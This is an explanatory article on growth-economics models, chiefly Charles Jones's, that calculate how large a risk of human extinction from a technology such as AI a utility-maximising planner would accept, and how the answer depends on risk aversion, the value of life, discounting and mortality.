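# Risk aversion and the acceptable probability of human extinction from technology

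## What the utility function assumes about life, consumption and extinction

Some technologies might make people much richer or longer-lived but might also kill everyone. Economists have asked how high the risk of extinction can be before a society would do better to forgo the technology. Their answers range from near certainty to a few in a million. The answers differ mostly because of assumptions about how fast extra consumption loses its value, what being alive is worth, how much future years count, and what a society could do instead of taking the risk. Most recent work uses artificial intelligence as its example, but the reasoning applies to any technology with the same potential benefits and risk.

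In the simplest form of the problem, a society has two options. It can stay as it is, with everyone alive and consuming what they consume today, or it can use the technology, in which case everyone dies with probability p, and everyone survives and is richer with probability 1 − p. Charles I. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, studied this choice in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In later slides, Jones (2025) calls it "The Oppenheimer Question" and asks whether you would accept a small one-time chance that everyone dies, of 1% or 10%, if growth would rise to 10% a year when nothing goes wrong.

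Most people can name an acceptable probability of extinction but would struggle to defend it. The economic approach is to derive one from choices people already make, such as what they pay for safety and how they treat gains and losses of income. Those choices may not be a good guide to extinction, but the method at least shows which assumption produces which answer.

### Expected utility and γ

A utility function, u(c), assigns a number to each level of consumption c, the goods and services a person uses in a year. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the models, a hypothetical social planner adds up everyone's utility and picks the option with the higher expected total. This separates the question of which option is best by a given measure of welfare from the questions of who would decide and whether anyone could enforce the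 decision.

Nearly all the models use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. The parameter γ, relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million.

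The falling value of a dollar makes a person averse to risk even if she has no special dislike of gambling, because the dollars she might win add little utility compared with the dollars she might lose. Take a person who consumes $40,000 a year and can bet on a coin flip that leaves her with $20,000 on tails. With log utility, she accepts if heads leaves her with more than $80,000, since a doubling then offsets a halving. With γ = 2, she refuses however much heads pays. With γ = 3, she refuses any such bet if tails would leave her with less than about $28,000.

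The refusals at γ = 2 and γ = 3 occur because CRRA utility has an upper bound when γ is above 1, but not when γ is 1 or below. With γ above 1, utility approaches this bound as consumption grows but never exceeds it. This limits how much any amount of wealth can be worth, and therefore how much extinction risk is worth taking to get it.

### Death, and the constant in the utility function

In the coin bet everyone survives, so only differences between levels of consumption matter. Add 100 to the utility of every level and no choice changes. Most of applied economics works this way and ignores the constant. Once one of the outcomes is death, the constant decides the result. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with this point and build it into their utility function, which Jones later applied to extinction:

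u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Setting the utility of death to zero is a convention, because a utility scale has no natural origin. The constant ū then determines how far life is above death, which cannot be settled by convention. When γ is above 1, utility without ū would be negative at every level of consumption, so everyone would be better off dead. For γ above 1, ū is also the upper limit of utility, because the second term approaches zero as consumption grows without limit.

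As consumption falls, utility eventually reaches zero. At that level of consumption, the zero point, being alive is worth exactly as much as being dead. A planner who maximised the sum of utilities would count the death of anyone poor enough to fall below it as a gain. Hall and Jones note that preferences are well behaved only as long as utility stays positive.

This framework treats extinction as the death of everyone at once and the loss of all the utility people would have enjoyed afterwards, with no further penalty. Jones points out that the planner therefore considers the death of 10% of the population equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, since nobody would remain to rebuild or remember. Jones accepts that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

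### What a year of life is worth

Setting ū requires evidence on how people trade money against survival. The usual source is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Hall and Jones illustrate the arithmetic using the cost of reducing risk. If it costs $2,000 to lower one person's risk of death by one in a thousand, then doing so for 1,000 people saves one life on average, at a total cost of $2 million. This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not a price on a particular person's life.

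Jones takes about $10 million for an American aged 40 who might live 40 more years. Spread over those years, that comes to $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of consumption, and Jones rounds the ratio to 6. This ratio is the value of a year of life, v:

v = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The numerator is the utility a person loses by losing a year of life. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts that loss into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of the person's consumption. If utility were a straight line from zero, v would be 1, because a year of life would be worth what the person consumed in it. Curvature raises v because the first few thousand dollars of consumption, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the last few thousand.

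For small risks, a person with v = 6 would give up about 6% of this year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year of life. The sums become large when the risk is to the rest of her life. Jones (2025) calculates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head in the United States.

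The estimate of v = 6 is rough, which affects later results. It applies to the average American, and v rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more. Under the calibration with γ = 2, someone who consumes twice the American average has a v of 13, while someone at half the average has a v of 2.5. Poorer people would therefore accept more danger for the same proportional gain. Dividing the value of a life evenly over 40 years also ignores discounting. If people give each year 3% less weight than the one before, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 for the current year and a v of nearly 11. The underlying value of a statistical life is also disputed, and official figures have changed over time. Six is a reasonable starting point, and most of what follows uses it so that results can be compared.

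Fixing v at 6 also fixes ū for each γ. If consumption is measured in units of today's American average, c = 1 today. An extra dollar of consumption then adds the same utility for every γ, and today's utility equals v, or 6. This requires ū = 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

Those constants imply a zero point, the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. This is a useful check on the utility function. Assuming consumption of $40,000 a year, the zero point is about $100 a year with log utility, about $5,700 with γ = 2, and about $11,100 with γ = 3. The last figure is hard to believe, because many people live on less than that and plainly consider their lives worth living. A function fitted to what Americans pay for safety may describe Americans who become richer tolerably well but fail for the world's poor, which is a reason for caution about any calculation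 meant to apply to all of humanity.

### The largest risk worth taking

The pieces now combine into a cutoff. Suppose that N people live at a constant standard for ever, and that the planner discounts future welfare at a yearly rate ρ. Welfare without the technology is N·u(before)/ρ. With the technology, everyone dies at once with probability p, which contributes zero, and otherwise welfare is N·u(after)/ρ. Using the technology is better if

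(1 − p)·u(after) > u(before).

N and ρ have dropped out, because they multiply both sides equally. Solving for the probability at which the two sides are equal gives the extinction cutoff:

p* = 1 − u(before)/u(after).

A risk is worth taking only if it is below p*, which can also be written as (u(after) − u(before))/u(after), the share of the survivors' utility that the technology has added. If the technology adds a tenth of that utility, the planner will accept up to a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

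The discount rate cancels only because both standards of living are constant. If consumption also grows without the technology, the comparison depends on when the gains arrive, and therefore on the discount rate. The one-period version leaves out timing, longer lives and the option of waiting so that the roles of γ and v are easy to see.

When γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility puts a ceiling on the cutoff. Let consumption after the gamble become infinite, the limiting case that economists call a singularity. Then u(after) equals ū, which in units of today's consumption is v + 1/(γ − 1). Today's utility is v. Substituting both into the cutoff gives

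highest possible p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v).

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1/7, or about 14%. With γ = 3 it is 1/13, or about 8%. Under these assumptions, a technology that only raises consumption cannot justify a larger risk, however rich it makes the survivors. This ceiling depends only on the product of (γ − 1) and v, so a higher value of life lowers it in the same way as greater curvature. For example, γ = 2 and v = 12 also give 1/13. In Jones's model of a singularity, the same fraction is multiplied by a second term, which lowers it further when the economy would have grown anyway.

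### The cutoff for small and large prizes

The table applies the cutoff formula to a range of prizes, with v = 6 throughout. Its entries come from this calculation, not from a published paper.

| Consumption of survivors | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Twice as high | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Ten times as high | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A hundred times as high | 43% | 14% | 8% |
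| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 8% |

For example, when γ = 2, the utility function is 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, at c = 1, and doubling consumption raises it to 6.5. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 6/6.5, or about 7.7%, which appears in the table as 8%.

γ hardly matters in the top row because, for a small improvement, the cutoff is approximately the percentage gain divided by v, which does not involve γ. With v = 6, a permanent 10% rise in consumption is worth an extinction risk of roughly 10%/6, or one in sixty. An objection that this risk is too high or too low is therefore an objection to the assumed value of life.

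In the bottom row, the cutoff depends almost entirely on γ. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the one before, so a large enough gain can outweigh any risk short of certainty. Under γ = 2, the first doubling delivers half of all the utility that further consumption can ever add, and a tenfold rise delivers nine-tenths. Under γ = 3, the first doubling delivers three-quarters and a tenfold rise 99%. Going from ten times today's consumption to a hundred times, or to infinity, then changes the cutoff by a percentage point or less. Jones explains the intuition in his slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have.

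Jones reports that GDP per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870, growing about 2% a year. At that rate, consumption doubles in 35 years and rises a hundredfold in about 230 years. At 10% a year, the hundredfold rise takes about 48 years. The gains people associate with a transformative technology therefore belong to the lower rows, where the choice of γ matters most.

What people pay for safer cars, or demand for dangerous work, concerns tiny risks and modest sums. The three utility functions almost coincide in that range, so such behaviour can be used to estimate v quite well but reveals little about how the functions differ at a hundred times today's consumption. Other choices, such as saving and investment, do provide evidence about γ, but they too involve consumption near present levels. CRRA utility extends this evidence to higher consumption by assuming that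 γ is the same at every level. Nobody has observed life at a hundred times American consumption, and a function could have γ = 2 near today's standard of living and still have no upper bound as consumption rises. The 14% therefore follows from the assumed function, but it is much less reliable as an estimate of the acceptable risk.

A cutoff of 100% for infinite consumption is also hard to accept. With log utility, the planner would accept a one-in-a-million chance of human survival if the survivors had infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics concentrates on γ above 1. This is a good reason not to trust log utility when consumption is infinite. It is a weaker objection to the 10% cutoff in the second row, where consumption only doubles and log utility gives an answer fairly close to the others.

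### One parameter with several jobs

In the extinction gamble, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines only how much utility survivors get from their extra consumption. It does not measure how a person feels about the danger of dying, although its name suggests that it does. The planner treats a 2% risk of extinction as exactly twice as bad as a 1% risk. A planner could also be averse to risk in total welfare, but the standard models do not assume this.

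In the standard model, the same γ also determines how willing people are to have less now in exchange for more later, since a high γ means that a richer future self gains little from an extra dollar. It determines how much a planner cares about inequality too, because moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises total utility by more when γ is high. There is no obvious reason why one number should fit all these attitudes, and survey evidence suggests that it does not. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people about their attitudes to risk, to inequality between people alive at the same time, and to inequality over time. The three attitudes were only weakly correlated.

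So an estimate of γ from savings behaviour may be a poor guide to how much risk a society should run for a large prize. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use CRRA utility for the same kind of gamble in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and they express this reservation about their own results. They note that it is unclear how a person's wish to smooth consumption over time relates to prudence about extinction, or how such attitudes should be combined across a population.

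The curvature of the utility function, γ, does not determine the value of life, so each needs its own evidence. When Hall and Jones vary γ while holding the value of a statistical life at $3 million, the constant in their utility function has to fall from about 132 at γ = 1.01 to 26 at γ = 2 and 22 at γ = 2.5. When they hold γ at 2 and raise the value of life to $5 million, the constant rises from 26 to about 43.

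Growiec and Prettner write CRRA utility without a free constant. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum. Given this assumption, the value of a year of life follows from γ and from how far above subsistence people live, and it may not match what people pay for safety. Two planners with the same γ can disagree widely about how much risk to accept if they value life differently.

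## Jones's first model, on how long to use a dangerous technology

The cutoff formula treats a technology as a single bet that society takes or refuses. But society can use some technologies for a while and then stop, and each year of use adds income and danger. Jones starts his working paper with this case. His planner chooses T, the number of years of use. Consumption starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g while the technology is in use, so it ends at c₀e^(gT). Each year of use also brings a risk δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT).

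Jones mostly leaves time out of the model. All the growth and danger come at the moment of the decision, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. "Forty years of use" therefore means the amount of growth and danger that 40 years would bring. Consumption does not grow without the technology, and a planner who stops using it keeps everything gained so far and faces no further risk. These simplifications mostly favour the technology.

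### The stopping rule

With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

(N/ρ) · e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

N and ρ again have no effect on the choice. Suppose the technology has already raised consumption to c, and the planner is considering a little more use. At a yearly rate, the extra danger costs δ·u(c) in expected utility, because everyone loses u(c) if the world ends. The extra growth adds g·c dollars to each person's consumption, and each dollar is worth u′(c). The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain:

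δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c).

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) turns u(c) into v, the value of a year of life. The rule becomes

v(c*) = g/δ,

where c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. The left side is what a year of life is worth to someone who consumes c*. The right side is the growth that the technology delivers per unit of extinction risk, which Jones calls the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the ratio is 10, and the planner continues until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

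When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so the planner eventually reaches that point. Another year of use still raises consumption by 10%, but that increase adds less and less utility compared with the life that people would lose.

### Forty years or four and a half

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, which he describes as giving AI the benefit of the doubt, and sets v at 6 for today's average American. The table gives the best choice when the risk is 1% a year. The rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3 are Jones's results, and the other two come from applying his rule to values of γ in between.

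| γ | Years of use | Consumption of survivors, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 22 | 9.3 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In every row v has to rise from 6 to 10, but the growth in consumption this requires depends heavily on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, where today's consumption is 1, so consumption must rise 55-fold. That is about the gap Jones reports between living standards in the United States and in the least developed countries. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Most of the fall in accepted risk happens between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, a difference that economists might consider small.

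Jones then doubles the risk to 2% a year. The ratio g/δ falls to 5, below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never uses the technology under any of Jones's three values of γ. With log utility, the planner accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly risk was 1%.

In his 2025 slides, Jones again gives a cutoff of 33% for log utility, but for γ = 2 or 3 he gives "2% or less", compared with 4% for γ = 2 in the working paper.

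The 33% is the risk of extinction from using the technology for the optimal 40 years. If the only choice were between taking a gamble for a 55-fold rise in consumption and not using the technology at all, a planner with log utility would accept a higher risk, up to 40%. Stopping after 20 years would reduce the risk to 18% and still give her 78% of the improvement in expected utility that 40 years would bring. So even under log utility, the argument for the last 20 years is much weaker than the argument for the first 20.

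### Whether to start and when to stop

At today's consumption, a year of use is worthwhile if δ·v is less than g. With v = 6 and g = 10%, the yearly risk δ must be below 10%/6, or 1.67%. γ does not affect this limit, because v is 6 today for every γ. For the values of γ in the table, γ affects only how fast v rises afterwards, and therefore when to stop. A planner with log utility and a planner with γ = 3 would start using the same technologies but stop at different times.

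In the starting test, the value of life matters at least as much as γ. With log utility and a 1% yearly risk, each year of consumption added to v shortens the best period of use by ten years. If v is 8 instead of 6, the planner stops after 20 years, with an 18% chance of extinction. If v is 10 or more, she never starts. Discounting future years by 3% gives a v of nearly 11, so at this risk she rejects the technology even with log utility, and no longer accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

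Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and other rates change the answer. Once γ and v are fixed, the total risk that the planner accepts depends only on g/δ, the ratio of growth to yearly risk. With log utility, she accepts a higher total risk from a safer technology because she uses it for much longer. At 0.5% a year, the best choice is 140 years of use and a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the accepted total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and yearly risk, and with γ = 3 it never exceeds about 2.9%. The contrast between log utility and higher values of γ therefore does not depend on Jones's choice of 1%, although the one-in-three chance of extinction does.

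### What happens when γ is below 1

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more and leaves lower values to the reader. At γ = 0.5 the model stops giving a usable answer. Matching v = 6 today requires the utility function 4 + 2√c. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, expected utility per person after T years of use is

4e^(−0.01T) + 2e^(0.04T).

The second term grows forever. Consumption rises by 10% a year, so its square root rises by 5%, and the falling chance of survival lowers that growth rate by only one percentage point. After 100 years of use, humanity has a 37% chance of having survived, and expected utility is 111, compared with 6 at the start. After 500 years, the chance of survival is below 1% and expected utility is close to a billion. A later stopping date is always better than an earlier one, so no date is best. But a planner who keeps postponing never stops, and humanity is then certain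 to die out, which is the worst outcome in the model.

The test for starting also fails when γ = 0.5. At a risk of 2% a year, which is above the 1.67% limit, expected utility falls at first and reaches its lowest point after a little under six years. It then recovers, passes its starting level after about 11 years, and grows without limit. The rule v(c*) = g/δ gives this lowest point, which is the worst time to stop. Someone who judged the technology by its first year would refuse it, even though expected utility is higher if it runs indefinitely. A person who considered the whole path would refuse to start only if the yearly risk were 5% or more.

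The reason is that with γ = 0.5, the value of a year of life falls from 6 years of consumption towards 2 as people get richer. If v is 6 today, it falls in this way for any γ below about 0.83, so the 1.67% limit holds only for γ above that value. At a 1% yearly risk, there is still a best stopping date when γ is slightly below 1, though the result is extreme. With γ = 0.95, it is 67 years of use and a 49% chance of extinction. At the same risk, no stopping date is best once γ falls below 0.9.

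In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives some reason to take such low values of γ seriously. In Jones's framework, the value of a statistical life rises by γ + 1/v per cent when consumption rises by 1%. The studies Lashkari cites put that rise at between 0.5% and 1%. Subtracting 1/v, which is 1/6 here, leaves a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

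These estimates come from people at today's incomes, so they cannot show that γ would stay at 0.5 at billions of times today's consumption, as the runaway result requires. A physical limit on consumption would also give the planner a finite stopping time. If consumption could never exceed a hundred times today's level, a planner with γ = 0.5 and a 1% yearly risk would stop on reaching the limit, after 46 years and with a 37% cumulative chance of extinction. So a γ below 1 does not necessarily imply accepting near-certain extinction, but it does make large risks look worthwhile for large finite gains.

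### Why rich and poor people would choose differently

Under the stopping rule, people with the same γ have the same target level of consumption, whatever they consume now. With γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the target is about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes $20,000 would want the technology used for 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. The average American, who consumes $40,000, would want it used for four and a half years. Someone who consumes $80,000 is already past the target and would not want it used at all.

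At a 2% yearly risk, the target falls to about $34,000. The average American is above it, so Jones's planner does not start using the technology. The person on $20,000 is still below it and would want more than five years of use, with a 10% chance of extinction. Jones's result that nobody starts at 2% therefore applies to people at or above average American consumption, and most people in the world consume less than that. But it would be rash to draw a global conclusion from this, because the utility function fits the lives of the very poor so badly.

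With log utility, income matters much less. Doubling a person's starting consumption shortens the 40 years of use by only about seven, so the person on $80,000 would still accept a 28% chance of extinction.

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview-based article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI because extra income is worth more to them. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems, whose choices expose everyone to the risk, may be more willing to gamble than the average person. A successful founder is rich, which raises v and favors caution, but she may also have a low γ. If she consumes ten times the American average and the yearly risk is 1%, she would refuse to use the technology at all with γ = 2, but with log utility she would want to use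 it for another 17 years and accept a 16% chance of extinction. Wealth alone therefore does not predict what the people building a technology will want.

Poor people would accept more risk than rich people only if v rises with income. If Lashkari's range for γ is right, v is roughly constant or falls as people get richer, so poor people would be no more willing to gamble than rich people, and possibly less willing.

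### Gains that go to some people and not others

Jones's planner assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. His rule also works for one person, with her own growth rate in place of the average. At v = 6 and a 1% yearly risk, using the technology is worthwhile to her only if her consumption grows by more than 6% a year. If the economy grows by 10% but her consumption grows by 3%, she should want the technology stopped. If she expects to become poorer, she has no reason to accept any extinction risk.

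*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models people who might lose in this way. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and a preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest, including the proofs. In the model, a household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that are private or do not exist yet. If AI suddenly becomes much more productive, the owners of those assets may take a larger part of total consumption, and the household cannot fully insure against the loss. Chen calls this jump in productivity a singularity, although output rises by a finite amount.

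In the main example, the jump has a 1% chance of happening each year and raises output by half. The household starts with 70% of total consumption. If the jump does not cause extinction, the household has a 70% chance of ending up with all of total consumption, which slightly more than doubles its own, and a 30% chance of its share halving, which cuts its consumption by a quarter. With γ = 10, the household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to block AI development. If it could trade the missing assets, it would consume 50% more in either case and would let development go ahead.

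That result depends on a γ far above the 2 or 3 in Jones's paper. With these odds, the household would refuse the jump only if γ were above about 5, ignoring extinction and the cost of blocking AI. The example shows how a lack of insurance can turn a cautious household against a technology that raises average income, but it gives little reason to expect that people with ordinary values of γ would oppose such a technology.

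The model's treatment of extinction is a more serious problem. Its utility function has no constant term, so when γ is above 1, death counts as an improvement. Chen writes in the preface that the proposition about blocking AI is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is removed. The model is therefore useful as an account of lost income, but it cannot be used to determine how much extinction risk to accept.

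Governments could partly solve the problem of lost income. In another of Chen's examples, output rises tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27% of the proceeds wasted, would instead leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption. Such transfers would bring the actual distribution of gains closer to the one Jones assumes. They would not address the danger of extinction, since no insurance or transfer can compensate anyone afterward.

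### The one-in-three figure in the press

The 33% result has become the best-known number in Jones's work on extinction, and it is often cited without its conditions. Focus.ua's *“Приемлемая” 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33 per cent probability of human extinction") is a Russian-language article that follows a report by the technology site Futurism. It quotes Jones's sentence in full, including the words "with log utility", but then says that he considers a 33% chance of humanity's death acceptable because AI could bring an economic boom.

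Jones's text does not support that reading. He writes that he is not trying to give an exact answer, and he introduces the yearly risks as illustrations. Alongside the one-in-three figure, he reports a 4% result for γ = 2 and finds that the planner should not start at all if the yearly risk is 2%. His point is that the answer changes sharply with the assumptions. He describes the log-utility models as "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk", and he told SIEPR that the one-in-three result surprised him. The same article reports his caution that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

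The word "optimal" causes some of the confusion. Jones writes that with log utility it is "optimal" to take the one-in-three chance. An economist will read this as a statement about what maximises a particular function, but other readers can easily take it as advice. Platypus Economics, a newsletter whose author is a friend of Jones, avoids the problem by asking whether readers would take the bet and answering that they would "under one standard economic assumption". It also explains how the answer changes if extra consumption eventually stops improving life. It puts the gain at 45 times today's income instead of 55 because it compounds the 10% growth annually, while Jones compounds it continuously.

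Jones's later employment has added to the dispute. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force* confirms that he went on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic. In June 2026, before the move, Miotti (2026) posted the one-in-three sentence on social media with news of the job, keeping the condition about log utility. Readers may reasonably want to know who employs an economist writing about the risks of AI. The calculation dates from November 2023, more than two years before the move, and anyone can check it using the stopping rule and three inputs: γ = 1, v = 6 and a growth rate ten times the yearly risk.

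## Jones's second model, on the largest one-time risk worth taking

In Jones's first model, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and a planner can limit the danger by stopping early. Stopping early doesn't help if the danger comes from switching the technology on at all. Jones's second model covers this case. Here δ is the probability that everyone dies on the day society adopts the technology. If humanity survives that day, the danger never returns, and the survivors get faster growth forever and perhaps a lower death rate.

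Jones solves for the largest δ at which the planner would still go ahead, so he needs no estimate of the danger. Readers can compare that cutoff with their own estimate of the risk. The second model also reintroduces time. Growth arrives year by year, the planner discounts it, and the economy would have grown even without the technology. The choice is still now or never, so the planner cannot wait until the risk is lower.

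### Deriving the cutoff

The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts the total at a rate ρ. The population grows at b − m, the birth rate minus the death rate, and each person's consumption grows at g. Births add people who will enjoy the future and deaths remove them, so the discount rate after allowing for population growth is R = ρ − b + m. Jones requires R to be positive, since welfare would otherwise be infinite. If γ is above 1, and consumption and population both start at 1, total welfare is

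U(g, m) = ū/R − 1/((γ − 1)(R + (γ − 1)g)).

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone's utility were at its ceiling, ū, from today onwards. The second term is the shortfall, the discounted total of how far people's utility falls below that ceiling. Growth shrinks the shortfall but does not affect the first term. A lower death rate reduces R and so raises the first term.

The cutoff has the same form as in the one-period problem, with the welfare of the whole future in place of one year's utility:

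δ* = 1 − U(without)/U(with).

Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without the technology and 10% with it, that 1% of people die each year, and that ρ − b is 1%. R is therefore 2%, and v is again 6.

With γ = 2, the ceiling on utility, ū, is 7, and the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. Utility today is 6, 1 below the ceiling. Without the technology, growth shrinks that gap by 2% a year and the planner discounts it by another 2%, so the total shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, and welfare is 325. With 10% growth, the total shortfall is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, and welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the technology made consumption infinite at once, there would be no shortfall, welfare would be 350, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

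Jones's full results include cases in which the technology also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

He uses γ = 1.01 as a stand-in for log utility because the formula needs γ above 1. With exact log utility, the cutoff without any change in the death rate is

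δ* = (g with − g without)/(g with + vR),

which comes to 8/(10 + 12), or 36%.

Jones takes the 35% as confirming the first model's one-in-three result. The two numbers are close partly by chance, since they measure different things. The 33% was the total risk a planner runs if she stops at the best moment, when she has gained a great deal. The 35% is a break-even risk, at which she gains nothing on average. It also depends on 10% growth continuing forever. If growth returned to 2% after 40 years, the cutoff at γ = 1.01 would fall from 35% to 23%. At γ = 2 it would only fall from 4.9% to 4.8%, because consumption would by then be 55 times today's and almost none of the shortfall would remain.

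### Infinite consumption, and the growth that was coming anyway

For a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged, the cutoff reduces to a product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R),

where g₀ is growth without the technology and R is ρ − b + m. The fraction on the left is the highest possible cutoff in the one-period problem, 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13 for γ = 3. The fraction on the right allows for the fact that the world would have grown richer anyway.

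The effect of ordinary growth is easiest to see with γ = 2. In an economy that never grew, people's utility would stay 1 below the ceiling for ever, and the shortfall would add up to 1/0.02, or 50. The cutoff would then be 50/350, or 1/7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year removes half of that shortfall without any gamble, so infinite consumption can remove only the remaining 25, and the cutoff falls to 1/14. With γ = 3, ordinary growth removes two-thirds of the shortfall, and the cutoff falls from 1/13 to 1/39. A society that expects to grow should therefore accept less risk than a stagnant one that is equally rich today. At γ = 2, the cutoff would be 9.5% with growth of 1% a year and 5.7% with growth of 3%.

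This also matters in the first model, where consumption grows only while the technology is in use. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) assumes 2% growth in the years when the technology is not in use. With γ = 1.01, a yearly risk of 1% and growth of 10% during use, this reduces the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction from 31% to 14%.

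How far the acceptable risk falls depends on the discount rate, ρ. With exact log utility and a constant population, the stopping rule v(c\*) = g/δ becomes v(c\*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ. If ρ is 2%, the planner stops after 10 years instead of 40 and accepts a 10% chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, she never starts. The result that she accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction therefore also assumes that the economy would otherwise stagnate.

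Jones said in his interview with SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This is a fair approximation for γ = 2 or 3. Growth of 10% removes about two-thirds of the shortfall at γ = 2 and nearly three-quarters at γ = 3, but infinite consumption would still justify 40% to 50% more risk than 10% growth would.

The comparison breaks down at γ = 1.01, where the cutoff jumps from 35% to 93%. Utility is then capped at 106, compared with 6 today, but consumption would have to rise to about 4 × 10²⁷ times today's level for utility to reach even half that cap. No physical economy could provide that much consumption, so the 93% cutoff is of little use for judging a real technology. The low cutoffs at γ = 2 and 3 do not depend on such high consumption.

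### Why a lower death rate changes the answer

Jones argues that a technology that could raise growth to 10% would probably also cure cancer and heart disease. In the right-hand column of each pair in the table, the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. R falls from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2, the first term of the welfare formula rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or 466.7. The shortfall is 1/0.115, or 8.7, so welfare is 458.0 and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29%.

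Almost all of that comes from the longer lives. If the technology lengthened lives but left growth at 2%, the shortfall would be 1/0.035, or 28.6, welfare would be 438.1, and the cutoff would be 25.8%. The same calculation gives 28% at γ = 1.01 and 25% at γ = 3. Curvature makes almost no difference here, although it moves the cutoff for faster growth from 35% to 2%.

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Extra consumption improves a year of life, but a year whose utility is already near its upper bound cannot improve much. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, however many years came before it, and extinction removes a full year's utility for each year lost. The planner can therefore compare years gained with years lost without knowing what a year is worth in money. If utility were constant over time, the cutoff would be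 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, for any γ and any v.

At γ = 2, raising v from 6 to 12 lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.6% for faster growth alone, but only from 29% to 27% for faster growth and longer life together. As Jones writes in his slides, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." In the first model, a person's chance of surviving T years of use is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the yearly risk of extinction and the ordinary death rate. If a technology raises the extinction risk by half a percentage point and lowers the death rate by the same amount, she gets the growth without a higher risk of dying.

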